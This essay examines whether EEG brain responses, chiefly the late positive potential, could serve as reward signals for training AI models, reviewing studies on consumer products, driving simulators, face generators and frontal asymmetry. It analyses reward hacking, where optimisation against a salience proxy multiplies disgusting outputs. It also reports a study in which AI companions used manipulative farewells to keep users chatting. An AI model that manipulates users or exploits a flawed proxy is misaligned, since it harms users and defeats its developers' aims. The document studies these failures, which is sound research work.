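The LPP ranks the pictures correctly in one of the three comparisons. The exact probabilities mean little, because the conversion from microvolts or rating points to score is arbitrary. A different scale would move the probabilities towards or away from one half, but would not change which picture scores higher.

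This illustration uses category averages, not results for individual pictures. The model ranks the unpleasant pictures higher only because they happened to be further from neutral than the pleasant ones. If the two sets had been equally salient, the predicted probability would have been one half, and with enough erotica in the pleasant set, the model would probably have ranked that set higher.

### What a negativity bias would add

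If the negativity bias were reliable, the amplitude would carry a little information about direction. The best rule would be to guess "disliked" whenever the amplitude is above the midpoint between the two averages. With the gap of 0.45 microvolts from the worked example and the illustrative noise of 10 microvolts per trial assumed earlier, this rule would be right about 51 per cent of the time on a single trial and about 56 per cent of the time on an average of 43 trials.

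A large amplitude is evidence of dislike, so a system that rewards large amplitudes uses that evidence backwards. Rewarding small amplitudes instead would rank pleasant pictures above unpleasant ones, but it would rank neutral pictures above both.

The direction of the bias may also depend on the strength of the response. *The role of selective attention in the positivity offset* describes how people rate pictures and words. When arousal is high, they rate unpleasant ones more negatively than they rate pleasant ones positively. When arousal is low, the pattern reverses, which psychologists call the positivity offset. These are ratings, not brain responses, but if the LPP followed the same pattern, a moderate amplitude would more likely indicate liking and a very large one dislike.

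### What optimisation does with the error

Even if a reward model ranks most pairs correctly, its errors can cause problems because training pushes the policy toward whatever outputs score highest, including ones the starting model rarely produced.

With the penalty for drifting from the starting model described earlier, the best possible policy has a known form:

π(y) ∝ πref(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Training multiplies each output's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The table shows the effect on a hypothetical image generator with four kinds of output and β set to 0.25. It gives the share of each kind before training and after training on three rewards. In the last column, disgusting images get an extra 0.5 points of reward to represent a negativity bias.

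| Output | Valence | Before training | Reward is valence | Reward is distance from neutral | Distance with negativity bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delightful | +4 | 8% | almost 100% | 80% | 35% |
| Mildly pleasant | +1 | 60% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Neutral | 0 | 30% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Disgusting | −4 | 2% | under 0.01% | 20% | 65% |
| Average valence | | 0.84 | 4.00 | 2.40 | −1.19 |

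Rewarding distance from neutral makes disgusting images ten times as common. The average valence still rises, because this generator started with four delightful images for every disgusting one and training preserves that ratio. The small bias in the last column is enough to reverse that balance. Even an asymmetry that would barely help anyone guess what a viewer felt can determine what the policy produces, because the exponential magnifies it.

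Mildly pleasant images disappear under all three rewards, but this matters more when the reward is distance. A policy trained on valence replaces them only with something better. Many requests have no delightful answer. A picture for a dentist's waiting room, for example, should probably be mildly pleasant and nothing more. For that request, a policy trained on valence would choose the mildly pleasant image, but one trained on distance would choose a disgusting one.

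A developer checking the reward before training might not notice the problem. Among the generator's original outputs, the biased reward has a correlation of 0.49 with valence, since most of the salient images are delightful. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in these terms, as when a proxy correlates with the true reward under the starting policy but leads to worse results once a policy optimises it. In its traffic control example, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes under ordinary driving, but a policy can raise the average speed and still do worse than typical human drivers on the true reward.

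### A measured case: engagement

Nobody has yet trained a large system on the LPP alone, but social media companies have spent years optimising engagement, which has a similar weakness. People reply to and linger on posts that infuriate them as well as posts that delight them, so high engagement doesn't show whether they liked a post.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of engagement-based ranking on Twitter. They recruited 806 users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting, replying or lingering for at least two minutes. Participants read the tweets in random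 order and reported how each made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Compared with the most recent tweets, the algorithm's choices made people angrier by 0.27 standard deviations, happier and more anxious by 0.12 each, and sadder by 0.09. The researchers had expected happiness to rise and anger, anxiety and sadness to fall, because they assumed that good feelings bring users back. The algorithm's tweets were also more partisan by 0.24 standard deviations, on a measure that counted distance from the political centre in either direction.

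Participants wanted the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the recent ones (0.06 standard deviations), and they wanted its political tweets less than recent political ones (−0.18). Engagement therefore carries some information about direction, perhaps because some kinds, such as retweeting, more often signal approval. It was the worst guide to what participants wanted on politics, where the anger that the algorithm amplified was strongest.

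Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by what the person had said they wanted. This reduced anger, sadness and anxiety and increased happiness. The drawback was that the tweets became less partisan almost entirely because those from the other political side dropped out. The pool was also small, and the algorithm had picked about half of it, so the experiment can't show what a whole platform ranked this way would look like.

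More recent work on the same platform, now called X, suggests that replies are part of the explanation. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues studied the feeds of 715 US users in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026). Posts that conflicted with users' stated values were more likely to appear in their feeds than posts that matched them, according to Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026). Epstein told 404 Media that the algorithm detects users' outrage and serves more of what caused it. Democrats in particular replied to posts to confront them, and those replies led the algorithm to show them more such posts.

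Chatbots can exploit the same weakness. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), 1,161 people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. On average, they sent 0.23 more messages after a polite farewell, 3.60 after the companion hinted that it had one more thing to say, and 1.59 after it role-played grabbing them by the arm to stop them leaving. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger helped explain the extra messages across all the manipulative farewells, but enjoyment explained none of them. A reward model that counted messages would score the grab about seven times as highly as the polite farewell.

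Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that this problem would remain even if a platform cared only about its users' happiness. In their model, a session can grow longer because the user still benefits from it, or because an impulsive part of the user keeps moving to the next item. The platform can observe only that the session is longer. They compare the platform to a host who refills a bowl of crisps because the guests keep eating, when the guests would rather the host took the bowl away. They propose collecting some other information about what users value, even a small amount.

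### What the argument leaves open

The argument rules out getting direction from the LPP's amplitude alone, but not from amplitude combined with other knowledge, such as how often the viewer likes the pictures. In the example of pictures three points and one point from neutral, the viewer prefers the more salient picture whenever they like it. If a viewer likes 90 per cent of the pictures in a set, at every level of salience, then ranking pairs by salience will be right 90 per cent of the time, before allowing for noise. The amplitude still doesn't help predict whether the viewer likes a single picture, but when liking is common it helps predict which of two pictures they like more.

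The LPP could still measure how strongly a viewer feels about each picture, but this would leave the strength of a preference between two pictures uncertain. If one picture is three points from neutral and the other is one point from neutral, they are two points apart when the viewer likes both or dislikes both, and four points apart when the viewer likes only one. A choice between them would show whether the viewer likes or dislikes the picture they feel more strongly about, but not whether the gap is two points or four.

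## Taking the direction from the situation

A large LPP could come from delight or disgust, but sometimes the situation rules one of them out. If the only thing that can startle a driver is the car in front braking, a strong response is negative. If a shop sells nothing that its customers find repulsive, a strong response to a product probably means the customer likes it.

In the simple model of the LPP from the previous section, this kind of assumption removes the absolute value:

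amplitude = a + b|v| + noise

If valence v is never positive, |v| equals −v, so the amplitude falls as valence rises and the designer can use minus the amplitude as a reward. If v is never negative, the amplitude rises with valence and the designer can use it directly. In both cases the reward is a noisy measure of valence that can rank pairs. The designer needs to supply only one sign for the whole set, whereas a normal reward model needs a label for every pair.

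However, the assumption has to hold for nearly every item. Among products with valences of +1, +2 and +3, a single product at −4 would rank highest.

### When salient means bad

In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated car to avoid situations that would produce a strong brain response in a human driver. They recruited 32 people and kept the data from 20, because the other 12 got motion sickness or did not engage enough with the task. Participants wore a virtual reality headset and an EEG cap, and used a steering wheel and pedals to drive in the CARLA driving simulator. They had to follow another car closely and believed that a third car was right behind them. The car in front braked without warning every four to seven seconds. In separate control sessions, software controlled the pedals and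 the participants only steered.

The researchers time-locked the EEG to the moment when the front car braked. They found a positive response 300 to 500 ms later, and it was larger when participants had to brake themselves than when the software braked for them. According to the supplement to *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, the response was strongest over the front and centre of the head, at about 392 ms.

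This response is a P3, not an LPP. It occurs earlier and further forward on the head, and Zhuang and colleagues interpret it as a sign of mental effort. The control sessions fit that interpretation, since the front car braked in both kinds of session but the response was larger when the driver had to act. Some of the difference may also come from moving the foot, since the researchers measured the response at an electrode on top of the head that is often used to study how people prepare movements.

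To turn the responses into labels, they smoothed the voltage in each trial and measured the difference between its highest and lowest points. Trials above 1.7 microvolts counted as "high" and the rest as "low". The researchers chose this threshold because it split the trials evenly, so a "high" response is roughly one above the group's median and doesn't necessarily mean that the braking was dangerous.

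Next, they trained a small neural network to predict the label from what the driver could see. Its input was a short sequence of simplified images in which each pixel showed only a category, such as road or vehicle. It predicted the label correctly in 82 per cent of the trials held back for testing. The network's prediction then replaced the brain response, so nobody had to wear an EEG cap while the simulated car learned to drive.

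The 82 per cent may not hold for new drivers. According to the supplement, the researchers divided the trials at random, so trials from the same driver could be in both the training and the test data. If some drivers habitually followed closely and had large responses, the network could have learned to recognise their following distance. Testing it on drivers excluded from the training data would show whether the result holds.

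The reward at each moment combined the network's prediction with several ordinary driving rules:

reward = β × p + collision penalty + idling penalty + following-distance term

Here p is the predicted probability of a high response, and β is −1. The car lost 100 points for a collision and received a small penalty for driving slower than 0.2 metres per second. The last term rewarded the car for staying between one and two seconds behind the car in front.

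The researchers made β negative because they regarded a strong response as a sign of strain or difficulty. If they had set β to +1, the same network and EEG data would have rewarded the car for getting into difficult situations.

Zhuang and colleagues trained each system five times with different random starting points, then tested it in a simulated town where it had not trained. The driving score runs from 0 to 100 and combines how much of the route the car completed with penalties for collisions.

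| Training method | Emergency braking | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted brain response | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |
| Reward model from pairwise human labels | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| Starting from imitation of human drivers | 55 ± 29 | 29 ± 3 |
| Neither brain response nor human labels | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |

If the figures after the ± signs are standard deviations over the five runs, the 13-point lead over human labels in emergency braking has a standard error of about 22 points, so it could easily be chance. The 63-point lead over plain reinforcement learning is about four times its standard error and is probably real. In the left turn, the lead over plain reinforcement learning was only 12 points, with a standard error of about 10. These estimates are rough because the reported spreads are odd. For the share of the route completed, the paper reports 85 ± 43, but five scores capped at 100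 that average 85 can't have a standard deviation above 40.

The comparison with human labels doesn't clearly show a time saving either. Three people spent a total of about ten hours comparing 2,000 pairs of two-second driving clips. The 20 drivers spent a total of about eight hours in the simulator, not counting the time needed to fit the caps or the 12 people whose data the researchers discarded.

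### Brain response or hazard detector?

The large improvement over plain reinforcement learning shows that the predicted response was a useful penalty, but not that the EEG made it useful. The network might predict whether a driver would respond strongly to a car ahead just by detecting whether the car is too close.

A hazard detector would also produce several of these results. When the researchers gave the network a single image instead of a sequence, its accuracy fell only from 82 to 80 per cent, so most of the useful information was visible in one frame. The trained car's own network focused more on the vehicle ahead than the other systems did, but any penalty for being too close to other vehicles could have that effect. In data held back from training, the trials that the researchers' network labelled "high" did have a larger P3 on average. A hazard detector would probably pass this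 test too, because hazards produced the P3.

The most informative control would be to train the same network on the same scenes, but with labels calculated from the simulator. For example, a scene could count as "high" if the time to collision was below a threshold chosen to split the trials evenly. This would take little extra work, since the simulator provides exact distances and speeds, and the team already calculates the time to collision for another part of the system. If the resulting car drove just as well, the EEG would have contributed nothing that the simulator couldn't provide.

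A second control would shuffle the EEG labels among trials in which the front car was equally close and the gap was closing equally fast. This would preserve the link between danger and brain response but remove whatever else made the response larger in one trial than in another. If the car then drove worse, the drivers' brains must have been responding to something useful beyond distance and closing speed. The supplement describes several variations of the network's design, but all of them use the original EEG labels.

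The negative sign also depends on the simulator being uneventful. Zhuang and colleagues mention that surprising events can produce a P3-like response even when they are unrelated to the task. On a real road, a driver might respond strongly to a friend waving from the pavement, and a car trained this way would learn to treat the friend as something to avoid. The researchers acknowledge that their network works only for the scenarios it was trained on.

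### When salient means good

Consumer researchers usually rely on the opposite assumption. Goto, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Can Brain Waves Really Tell If a Product Will Be Purchased?*, recorded EEG from students in Malaysia while they looked at 12 similarly priced products from local shops, such as chocolates, earphones, a bag of rice and a shoe rack. Each product appeared 30 times, in photographs from ten angles. Afterwards the students chose between every possible pair of products seven times. They also stated how much they would pay for each product, knowing that they might actually receive one. Of the 40 students, 36 had enough clean EEG data to analyse.

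The LPP over the back of the head from 400 to 800 ms averaged 4.52 microvolts for the six products that students chose most often and 2.51 for the six they chose least often. Slower positive waves showed the same difference for up to three seconds. This replicated an experiment that Goto and others published in 2017, which also found larger late potentials for preferred goods.

Goto and colleagues then tested whether the response to a single product could show whether that product was popular or unpopular. A popular product passed if its response was reliably larger than the average for the unpopular group and not reliably smaller than the average for the other popular products. Unpopular products had to pass the reverse test. Eight of the 12 products (67 per cent) passed using the LPP. Across all the parts of the response that the researchers examined, the figure was 71 per cent. The responses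 were averaged over 36 people and about 25 showings per person, so these results don't indicate how well one person's response to a single showing would predict that person's choice.

The published averages also allow a rough check of how well the LPP ranks pairs of products, which is what a reward model must do. The more popular product had the larger LPP in 46 of the 66 possible pairs, or 70 per cent. The LPP correctly ranked 34 of the 36 pairs with one product from each group, but only 12 of the 30 pairs within a group, which is no better than guessing. The second most popular product had a smaller LPP than the least popular one (2.87 against 3.57 microvolts). Some of these errors may arise because students disagreed about the products, which the averages hide.

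The LPP could separate the two groups because of the products the shop stocked. The unpopular ones were a thermometer, a pack of canned drinks, a set of mugs, a shoe rack, a mosquito killer and a calculator. Few people feel strongly about such things, so low preference probably meant indifference. Salience and valence rise together only when preferences range from indifference to liking.

The students' choices can't confirm this, because choosing between two products doesn't show whether someone likes both or neither. Adding a few repulsive products, such as a mouldy loaf, would test it. If the LPP tracks salience, the loaf should produce a larger response than the shoe rack, although almost everyone would prefer the shoe rack.

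Food may also explain part of the result. Goto and colleagues note that the popular group contained more food than the unpopular one. The appetitive system responds to food, so chocolates might produce a large LPP even in someone who would rather have the earphones.

### When the set includes something unpleasant

Guo, Li and colleagues found a similar pattern for humanoid robots in *Evaluating users’ preference for the appearance of humanoid robots via event-related potentials* (2022). Participants sorted the robots by whether they liked their appearance, and the preferred robots produced a larger LPP. The researchers propose that designers could use such responses to evaluate a robot's appearance.

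Robots are a riskier choice than household goods because some of them make people uncomfortable. According to the "uncanny valley" theory, people like robots more as they become more human-like, until they look almost human and start to seem eerie. Wu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *How the Degree of Anthropomorphism of Human-like Robots Affects Users’ Perceptual …*, showed 42 people robots with low, medium and high resemblance to humans. The researchers expected participants to find the least human-like robots cute, the middle group neutral and the most human-like ones uncanny.

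The middle group produced the largest LPP, though people did not find these robots the most pleasant. A designer who assumed that a larger LPP meant greater liking would have picked the wrong robots. The result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the LPP follows salience, at least if the middle group really did seem neutral. Perhaps people had to look longer at these robots to decide how they felt about them.

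The LPP may not be a very sensitive measure of liking, even when everything in a set is pleasant. Carlton and colleagues compared only pleasant kinds of things and found just a small difference in LPP between students' favourites and the kinds they ranked lowest.

### When an instruction sets the direction

Researchers can also create a suitable situation by telling people what to look for. As described earlier, pictures produce a larger late response when they are relevant to the viewer's task. If viewers are asked to notice things they like, only those things are relevant to the task.

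*Collaborative Filtering with Preferences Inferred from Brain Signals* (Davis, Spapé and Ruotsalo, 2021) describes a recommender system built with this approach. The researchers showed 31 people 240 computer-generated faces, at a rate of two per second, and asked them to make a mental note whenever they found a face attractive. After each of three blocks, participants clicked on the faces they had found attractive. Each participant's rating of a face was the number of times they had clicked on it, from 0 to 3.

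The brain response rose with the rating. From 250 to 350 ms at the front of the head, it averaged 0.23 microvolts for faces that a participant never picked, then 0.80, 1.11 and 1.22 for those picked once, twice and three times. From 350 to 500 ms, further back on the head, it also grew with each additional pick, although the difference between one and two picks was not reliable.

The researchers trained decoders for each participant to predict the ratings from single responses. On a scale from 0 (the lowest rating) to 1 (the highest), the better of two decoders had an average error of 0.35 and the other had 0.41, compared with 0.53 for random guesses.

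Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat, though. If guesses vary as widely as the true ratings but independently of them, their errors are √2 times as large as those from giving every face the average rating. Using the average would have given an error of about 0.37, so the better decoder did only slightly better than a method that uses no EEG, and the other did worse.

The recommender did better by pooling people's responses. It used collaborative filtering, which predicts what someone will like from the preferences of people with similar tastes. Davis and colleagues filled a table of participants and faces with the ratings their decoders had predicted, hid some of those ratings, and predicted them from the rest. The best version had an error of 0.29, and overall the results came close to those from ratings participants had given by clicking. Pooling probably helps because it averages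 out some of the noise and because people partly agree about which faces are attractive. But the decoders still needed each participant's clicks for training.

The same group used the method to generate new faces. The University of Helsinki's *Beauty is in the brain of the beholder* describes how 30 volunteers looked at generated portraits and focused on the ones they found attractive. A decoder estimated from the EEG which faces these were. The image generator represented each face as a list of 512 numbers, so the researchers could combine the lists for the chosen faces into a new list and have the generator draw the result. They then showed each volunteer the new portraits among matched controls in a double-blind test. The new portraits matched the volunteers' preferences with over 80 per cent accuracy. Wells, in *Why A.I. knows who you find attractive better than you do*, gives the figure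 as 83 per cent.

This is the most impressive demonstration that a late brain response can guide a generator towards things a person likes. It worked because the volunteers were looking for attractive faces. Digital Trends' *Freaky new A.I. scans your brain, then generates faces you’ll find attractive* explains that the generator relied on the P3, which could have meant something different if people had been looking for something else. Michiel Spapé, the paper's first author, stressed that the team couldn't tell from arbitrary EEG data whether someone was looking at an attractive person.

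### Reversing the instruction

The group's other experiments also show that the instruction determines the direction. Kangassalo, Spapé and Ruotsalo (2020), in *Neuroadaptive modelling for generating images matching perceptual categories*, used much the same method, but asked volunteers to look for features such as old or smiling faces. The generator then produced such faces, which is not evidence that the volunteers preferred them. The Helsinki Institute for Information Technology's *Novel neuroadaptive generative modelling* reports 31 volunteers and an accuracy of 83 per cent.

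*EEGFaceSem* (Ma, Davis and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test because its tasks came in opposite pairs. Thirty people looked for smiling faces in some blocks and unsmiling faces in others, and likewise for old and young, male and female, and blond and dark-haired. Each block showed 70 faces, 20 of which matched the instruction. The matching faces produced a larger response from about 250 to 600 ms.

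The researchers trained decoders to recognise matching faces from single responses. The best kind, trained separately for each person, scored a matching face above a non-matching one 74 per cent of the time on average. It did about equally well when people looked for smiles (76 per cent) and when they looked for unsmiling faces (74 per cent). So the same smile could produce a large response in one block and a small one in the next, although the viewer's feelings about smiling had presumably not changed. Some of the effect may come from the rarity of matching faces, which made up less than a third of each block.

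These studies shouldn't count as several independent confirmations. Ma and colleagues report the same number of women and the same average, spread and range of ages as Davis and colleagues, so the two studies probably had mostly the same volunteers.

### What the instruction costs

An instruction supplies the direction only if people follow it. Participants in these experiments had to judge every face and keep track of which ones they found attractive, so the feedback was not really effortless or unconscious. A mouse click would record the same judgement without decoding errors. The method is more useful for people who can't click, and it may also save time, since the faces appeared faster than most people could click.

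The instruction also doesn't stop other things from producing a large response. Unpleasant pictures raise the LPP even when the viewer hasn't been asked to look for them, so the decoder could classify a badly distorted face as attractive.

Davis and colleagues avoided this problem by having someone check the generated faces and remove any with obvious errors, such as distorted features or jewellery in place of eyes. That was sensible for their experiment, but it removed the images most likely to reveal a mistake in the sign. A generator being trained on the responses would still produce such images, and its reward model would have to score them without having been trained on anything like them.

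### When outputs can please or offend

General reward models score answers to almost any request, so salience shouldn't always raise the score or always lower it. A joke may delight one reader and insult another. A picture of a spider may be just what a biology teacher asked for but upset someone with a phobia. Whether salience should raise or lower the score can depend on both the output and the person looking at it.

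Responses to text are also harder to time than responses to faces. A face appears all at once, so researchers know when to start measuring. The best or worst sentence in a chatbot's answer may come half a minute after the person starts reading, and the EEG alone doesn't show which sentence caused a response.

Checking a sample of outputs in advance may not be enough to justify the assumption, because training changes which outputs are common. Suppose 10 per cent of an image generator's outputs are very pleasant (a valence of +3), one in 10,000 is repulsive (−4), and the rest are mildly pleasant (+1). Someone who looked at a thousand images would probably see nothing repulsive and might conclude that a larger LPP always means greater liking.

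If the reward is the distance from neutral, the previous section's formula for the best possible policy gives the share of repulsive images after training. This share rises from 0.01 per cent to about 5 per cent with a penalty weight β of 0.25, and to 96 per cent with a weaker penalty of β = 0.1. The assumption was correct for 99.99 per cent of the original images, but training increases the probability of the exceptions the most.

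Assuming that salient means bad would be safer in this respect, but it would favour dull outputs. This may be acceptable for a car, since most passengers want an uneventful journey, but it would make a model bad at telling stories.

A designer could try to restore the assumption by using a classifier to set aside anything violent, insulting or disgusting, and the LPP to rank only what remained. This could work for requests where people broadly agree about what is unpleasant. But the classifier would need labelled examples of what people dislike, and it would have to recognise new kinds of unpleasant output that the policy began producing during training.

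## Taking the direction from other parts of the brain response

In the seconds after a picture appears, an EEG records other brain responses besides the LPP. If one of them differs between liked and disliked things, a designer could take the strength of a reaction from the LPP and its direction from that other response, without restricting the material or telling viewers what to look for.

The simplest version multiplies the two:

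reward = direction × strength

Direction is +1 for liked and −1 for disliked, and strength is the distance from neutral. The direction doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose it is right with probability q for every picture. A picture with valence v then earns v when the direction is right and −v when it is wrong, so its average reward is

q × v − (1 − q) × v = (2q − 1) × v

With q = 0.55, the average reward is a tenth of the true valence, which is still enough to rank pictures correctly once a reward model has pooled enough responses. But if q is below one half for some kind of picture, the average reward has the opposite sign to the true valence, so pictures of that kind are ranked backwards, and more data would only reinforce the error. A small difference in voltage could therefore be useful, as long as its sign is the same across people and material.

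### A formula for liking

Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) make the most explicit proposal of this kind in *The Study of Human Preference Based on Integrated Analysis*. Fourteen students looked at pictures of hats, scarves, fruit, snacks, drinks and pets for two seconds each, and pressed a key to mark each one as liked, neutral or disliked. They used the three answers about equally often (31, 35 and 34 per cent). Goto and colleagues' shop products probably ranged only from indifferent to liked, so these pictures were better for testing direction, although disliking a hat is a mild reaction.

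The researchers combine the LPP with the N1, a brief negative ERP at about 100 ms that psychologists associate with early visual attention. They propose three formulas:

intensity = −F100 × P550

tendency = −A500 + 0.05 × (P530 − P440)

score = √|intensity| × tendency

F is the voltage at the front of the head, P is the voltage over the parietal area (towards the back), and A is the average voltage over the whole scalp. The numbers are times in milliseconds. The frontal voltage at 100 ms is normally negative and the parietal voltage at 550 ms is normally positive, so the minus sign makes intensity positive. If either voltage is near zero, so is the intensity.

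The tendency formula relies on a difference in the voltage averaged across all electrodes. Around 500 ms, this average was negative for liked pictures and positive for disliked ones. The second term is a small correction, because the voltage was slightly higher for disliked pictures early in the LPP and for liked ones later.

Take an invented picture with F100 = −3, P550 = 4, A500 = −1.2, P440 = 3.2 and P530 = 4.2 microvolts:

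intensity = 3 × 4 = 12

tendency = 1.2 + 0.05 × 1.0 = 1.25

score = √12 × 1.25 ≈ 4.3

The positive score means "liked". If A500 were +1.2 and everything else stayed the same, the tendency would be −1.15 and the score about −4.0. The correction adds only 0.05 in both cases, so the direction depends almost entirely on A500.

The paper describes the voltage at 500 ms in two incompatible ways. In the average over all electrodes, the voltage is negative for liked pictures and positive for disliked ones. In the scalp maps for the same moment, it is most positive for liked pictures, especially at the front, and weakly negative for disliked ones. If the maps are right, A500 should be higher for liked pictures, and the formula would label them as disliked.

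The descriptions of the LPP conflict too. In the abstract, Li and colleagues report a larger LPP for both liked and disliked items, but in the discussion they write that disliked products tended to produce a smaller one, sometimes smaller than neutral products did. They also describe the N1 inconsistently, putting neutral pictures between liked and disliked ones in one passage and last in another, which is the order the intensity formula requires.

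A500 also falls in the middle of the LPP, and several of the 15 electrodes sit where the LPP is large, so the tendency is partly an LPP with its sign reversed. A picture that someone loves could produce a large positive voltage over most of the head, which the formula would score as strong dislike.

There are also reasons to doubt the recordings. Li and colleagues filtered out fluctuations slower than one cycle per second, a limit a hundred times higher than the one Revers and colleagues used. Since the LPP can last a second or more, this filter would remove much of it and could leave artificial dips on either side. Li and colleagues also describe a clear positive peak at 0 ms, the moment the picture appeared. The brain can't respond to a picture that quickly, so the peak suggests interference or a timing error.

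The researchers call several differences significant, but they give no test statistics or p values. They derived the formulas from 14 students' averages and report no test on new people or new pictures. They also don't report how often the score agreed with the students' own key presses. Pairing the LPP with a second feature is still a reasonable idea, but these formulas provide no evidence that it works.

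### After the first second and a half

The data are much better for a later part of the response. Revers and colleagues analysed the EEG of 224 participants until 2500 ms. The participants showed the usual LPP for both pleasant and unpleasant pictures, but from about 1500 ms, voltages were highest for unpleasant pictures, lower for neutral ones and lowest for pleasant ones. In this later window, voltage was 0.26 microvolts lower for each additional point of rated valence (p < 0.001). Neither arousal nor salience predicted it (p = 0.34 and 0.75).

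If this held for all material, the late voltage with its sign reversed would be a rough measure of both the direction and strength of valence, and the LPP would not be needed.

The slope predicts a difference of about 1.1 microvolts between the average pleasant and the average unpleasant picture, which is small for a single trial. With the same illustrative noise of 10 microvolts as before, a guess from one trial would be right about 52 per cent of the time, and a guess from an average of 43 trials about 64 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent would take almost 900 trials. But a reward model could pool trials from many similar pictures, so the small effect alone doesn't rule out the late window.

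The ordering of the three categories is less certain than the slope suggests. Unpleasant pictures kept producing higher voltages than the other two until the recording ended, but pleasant and neutral pictures no longer differed reliably after 1332 ms. A straight line fitted to the three categories would slope downwards even if pleasant and neutral pictures produced identical voltages. The late window may therefore detect only unpleasantness, which would help a generator avoid unpleasant images but not produce pleasant ones.

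A bigger problem is that the same group had already found the opposite order. In *Neural responses to facial attractiveness*, Revers, Van Deun and colleagues (2023) showed 48 people faces with neutral expressions. They compared the tenth of faces each person found most attractive with the middle and least attractive tenths. From 450 to 850 ms, both extremes produced larger voltages than the middle. From 1000 to 3000 ms, attractive faces produced larger voltages than unattractive ones. Both effects appeared only for faces of the gender the viewer preferred.

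Because of that result, the researchers had predicted that pleasant photographs would also produce the larger late voltages in the new experiment. They found a clear difference, but the pleasant photographs produced the smaller voltages.

Revers and colleagues suggest allostasis as the explanation. This is the body's management of the resources it needs to survive, grow and reproduce. The brain may keep processing a picture after the first second only if its content bears on these needs. An attractive face of the preferred gender bears on reproduction, and a threat or a mutilated body bears on survival, but most of the pleasant photographs in the newer experiment bore on neither. Revers and colleagues point out that this could also explain why both pleasant and unpleasant pictures kept the voltage raised in the six-second experiment by Cuthbert and colleagues, since the pleasant pictures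 there included erotica.

They didn't measure how relevant the pictures were to the participants' bodily needs, and they call the explanation an untested hypothesis. If it is correct, the late window measures a kind of significance rather than direction, and it matched valence only because of the pictures used in each experiment, just as the LPP's apparent negativity bias did.

If a designer used minus the late voltage as the direction, based on the results for photographs, an image generator would learn to avoid gore but would also favour unattractive faces in portraits. Reversing the sign would fix the portraits but reward gore. The designer could instead set the sign separately for each kind of material, using a few examples labelled by people. That might work for a generator that makes only portraits or only landscapes. For a general one, nobody knows how many kinds there are, or which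 sign to use for a picture of an attractive person with a bleeding head.

### The balance between left and right

Frontal alpha asymmetry is a much older candidate. It compares the two sides of the brain instead of different moments in the response. Alpha waves are rhythms of about 8 to 12 cycles per second, and they usually weaken where the cortex is more active. Researchers typically compare their power at two frontal electrodes, F4 on the right and F3 on the left:

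asymmetry = ln(alpha power at F4) − ln(alpha power at F3)

If the power is 6 units on the right and 4 on the left, the asymmetry is ln(1.5), or about 0.41. The weaker rhythm on the left suggests that the left side is more active.

Interest in the two sides grew out of observations of people with brain damage. Damage to the left hemisphere often made patients fearful and pessimistic, while damage to the right could make them inappropriately cheerful. Some psychologists concluded that the left frontal cortex handles positive feelings and the right handles negative ones. Others think the sides correspond to the urges to approach something or avoid it.

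Anger separates these theories because it is unpleasant but makes people want to confront whatever caused it. *Replication of Prefrontal Asymmetry in Approach-Avoidance Motivation in fMRI* (Karpel, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) reports that experiments on anger have found more activity on the left, which supports the approach-avoidance theory. So even if the asymmetry worked perfectly, it would score an infuriating post like a delightful one. Twitter's ranking algorithm had a similar problem because it counted angry replies as engagement.

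The sign may also differ between people. Karpel and colleagues describe EEG evidence that approach motivation goes with activity on the left side of the brain in right-handed people but on the right in left-handed people. They suggest that approach motivation is located on the side that controls the hand a person would use to attack. A designer could correct for this by asking which hand someone writes with. Drugs may be harder to correct for. *Dopamine-D2-Receptor Blockade Reverses the Association Between Trait Approach Motivation and Frontal Asymmetry* reports that, in an experiment with 181 men, a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor reversed the usual relationship between frontal asymmetry and how strongly a person tends to pursue rewards.

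Karpel and colleagues tried to repeat an influential brain-scanning experiment that had separated approach from pleasantness and found more activity on the left for approach. Twenty-three right-handed people learned about a fictional tribe that eats insects and sweets but not meat or fungus. They then judged whether the tribe would eat various foods, so they had to answer "eat" for a revolting insect and "not eat" for an appealing piece of meat. Neither approach (p = 0.12) nor pleasantness (p = 0.46) reliably shifted the left-right balance in the same frontal region. The sample was small and the scanner measured blood flow instead of alpha waves, so this is only moderate evidence against the theory.

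A more direct test for a reward signal is whether the asymmetry changes when someone sees something pleasant. In *Exploring Brain Dynamics Within the Approach–Avoidance Bias*, the asymmetry did not differ between pleasant and unpleasant trials, whether the researchers used one electrode on each side (p = 0.961) or averaged seven (p = 0.604). *Frontal alpha asymmetry and instructed satisfaction-rating changes after price presentation*, a pilot study, found that the asymmetry was related to how people revised their satisfaction with something after learning its price. But the paper lists at least three explanations that fit this result, including the mental effort of revising a rating. The relationship also appeared outside the period when a reaction to the price could have caused it.

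The larger samples mostly concern depression, which the theory links to weaker activity on the left. In *No relationship between frontal alpha asymmetry and depressive disorders*, Kołodziej, Magnuski and colleagues (2021) ran 270 analyses on data from five studies. Thirteen of them (4.8 per cent) gave a significant result, about as many as the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce by chance. *Frontal and parietal EEG alpha asymmetry*, a study of how consistent the measure is in 370 people, cites a meta-analysis that found no strong relationship between the asymmetry and major depression.

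Depression lasts for weeks or months, so these results don't rule out a brief shift when someone sees a picture they like. But they weaken the case for trusting the measure, because its link with depression was one of the best-known findings about it.

### Early and frontal voltages

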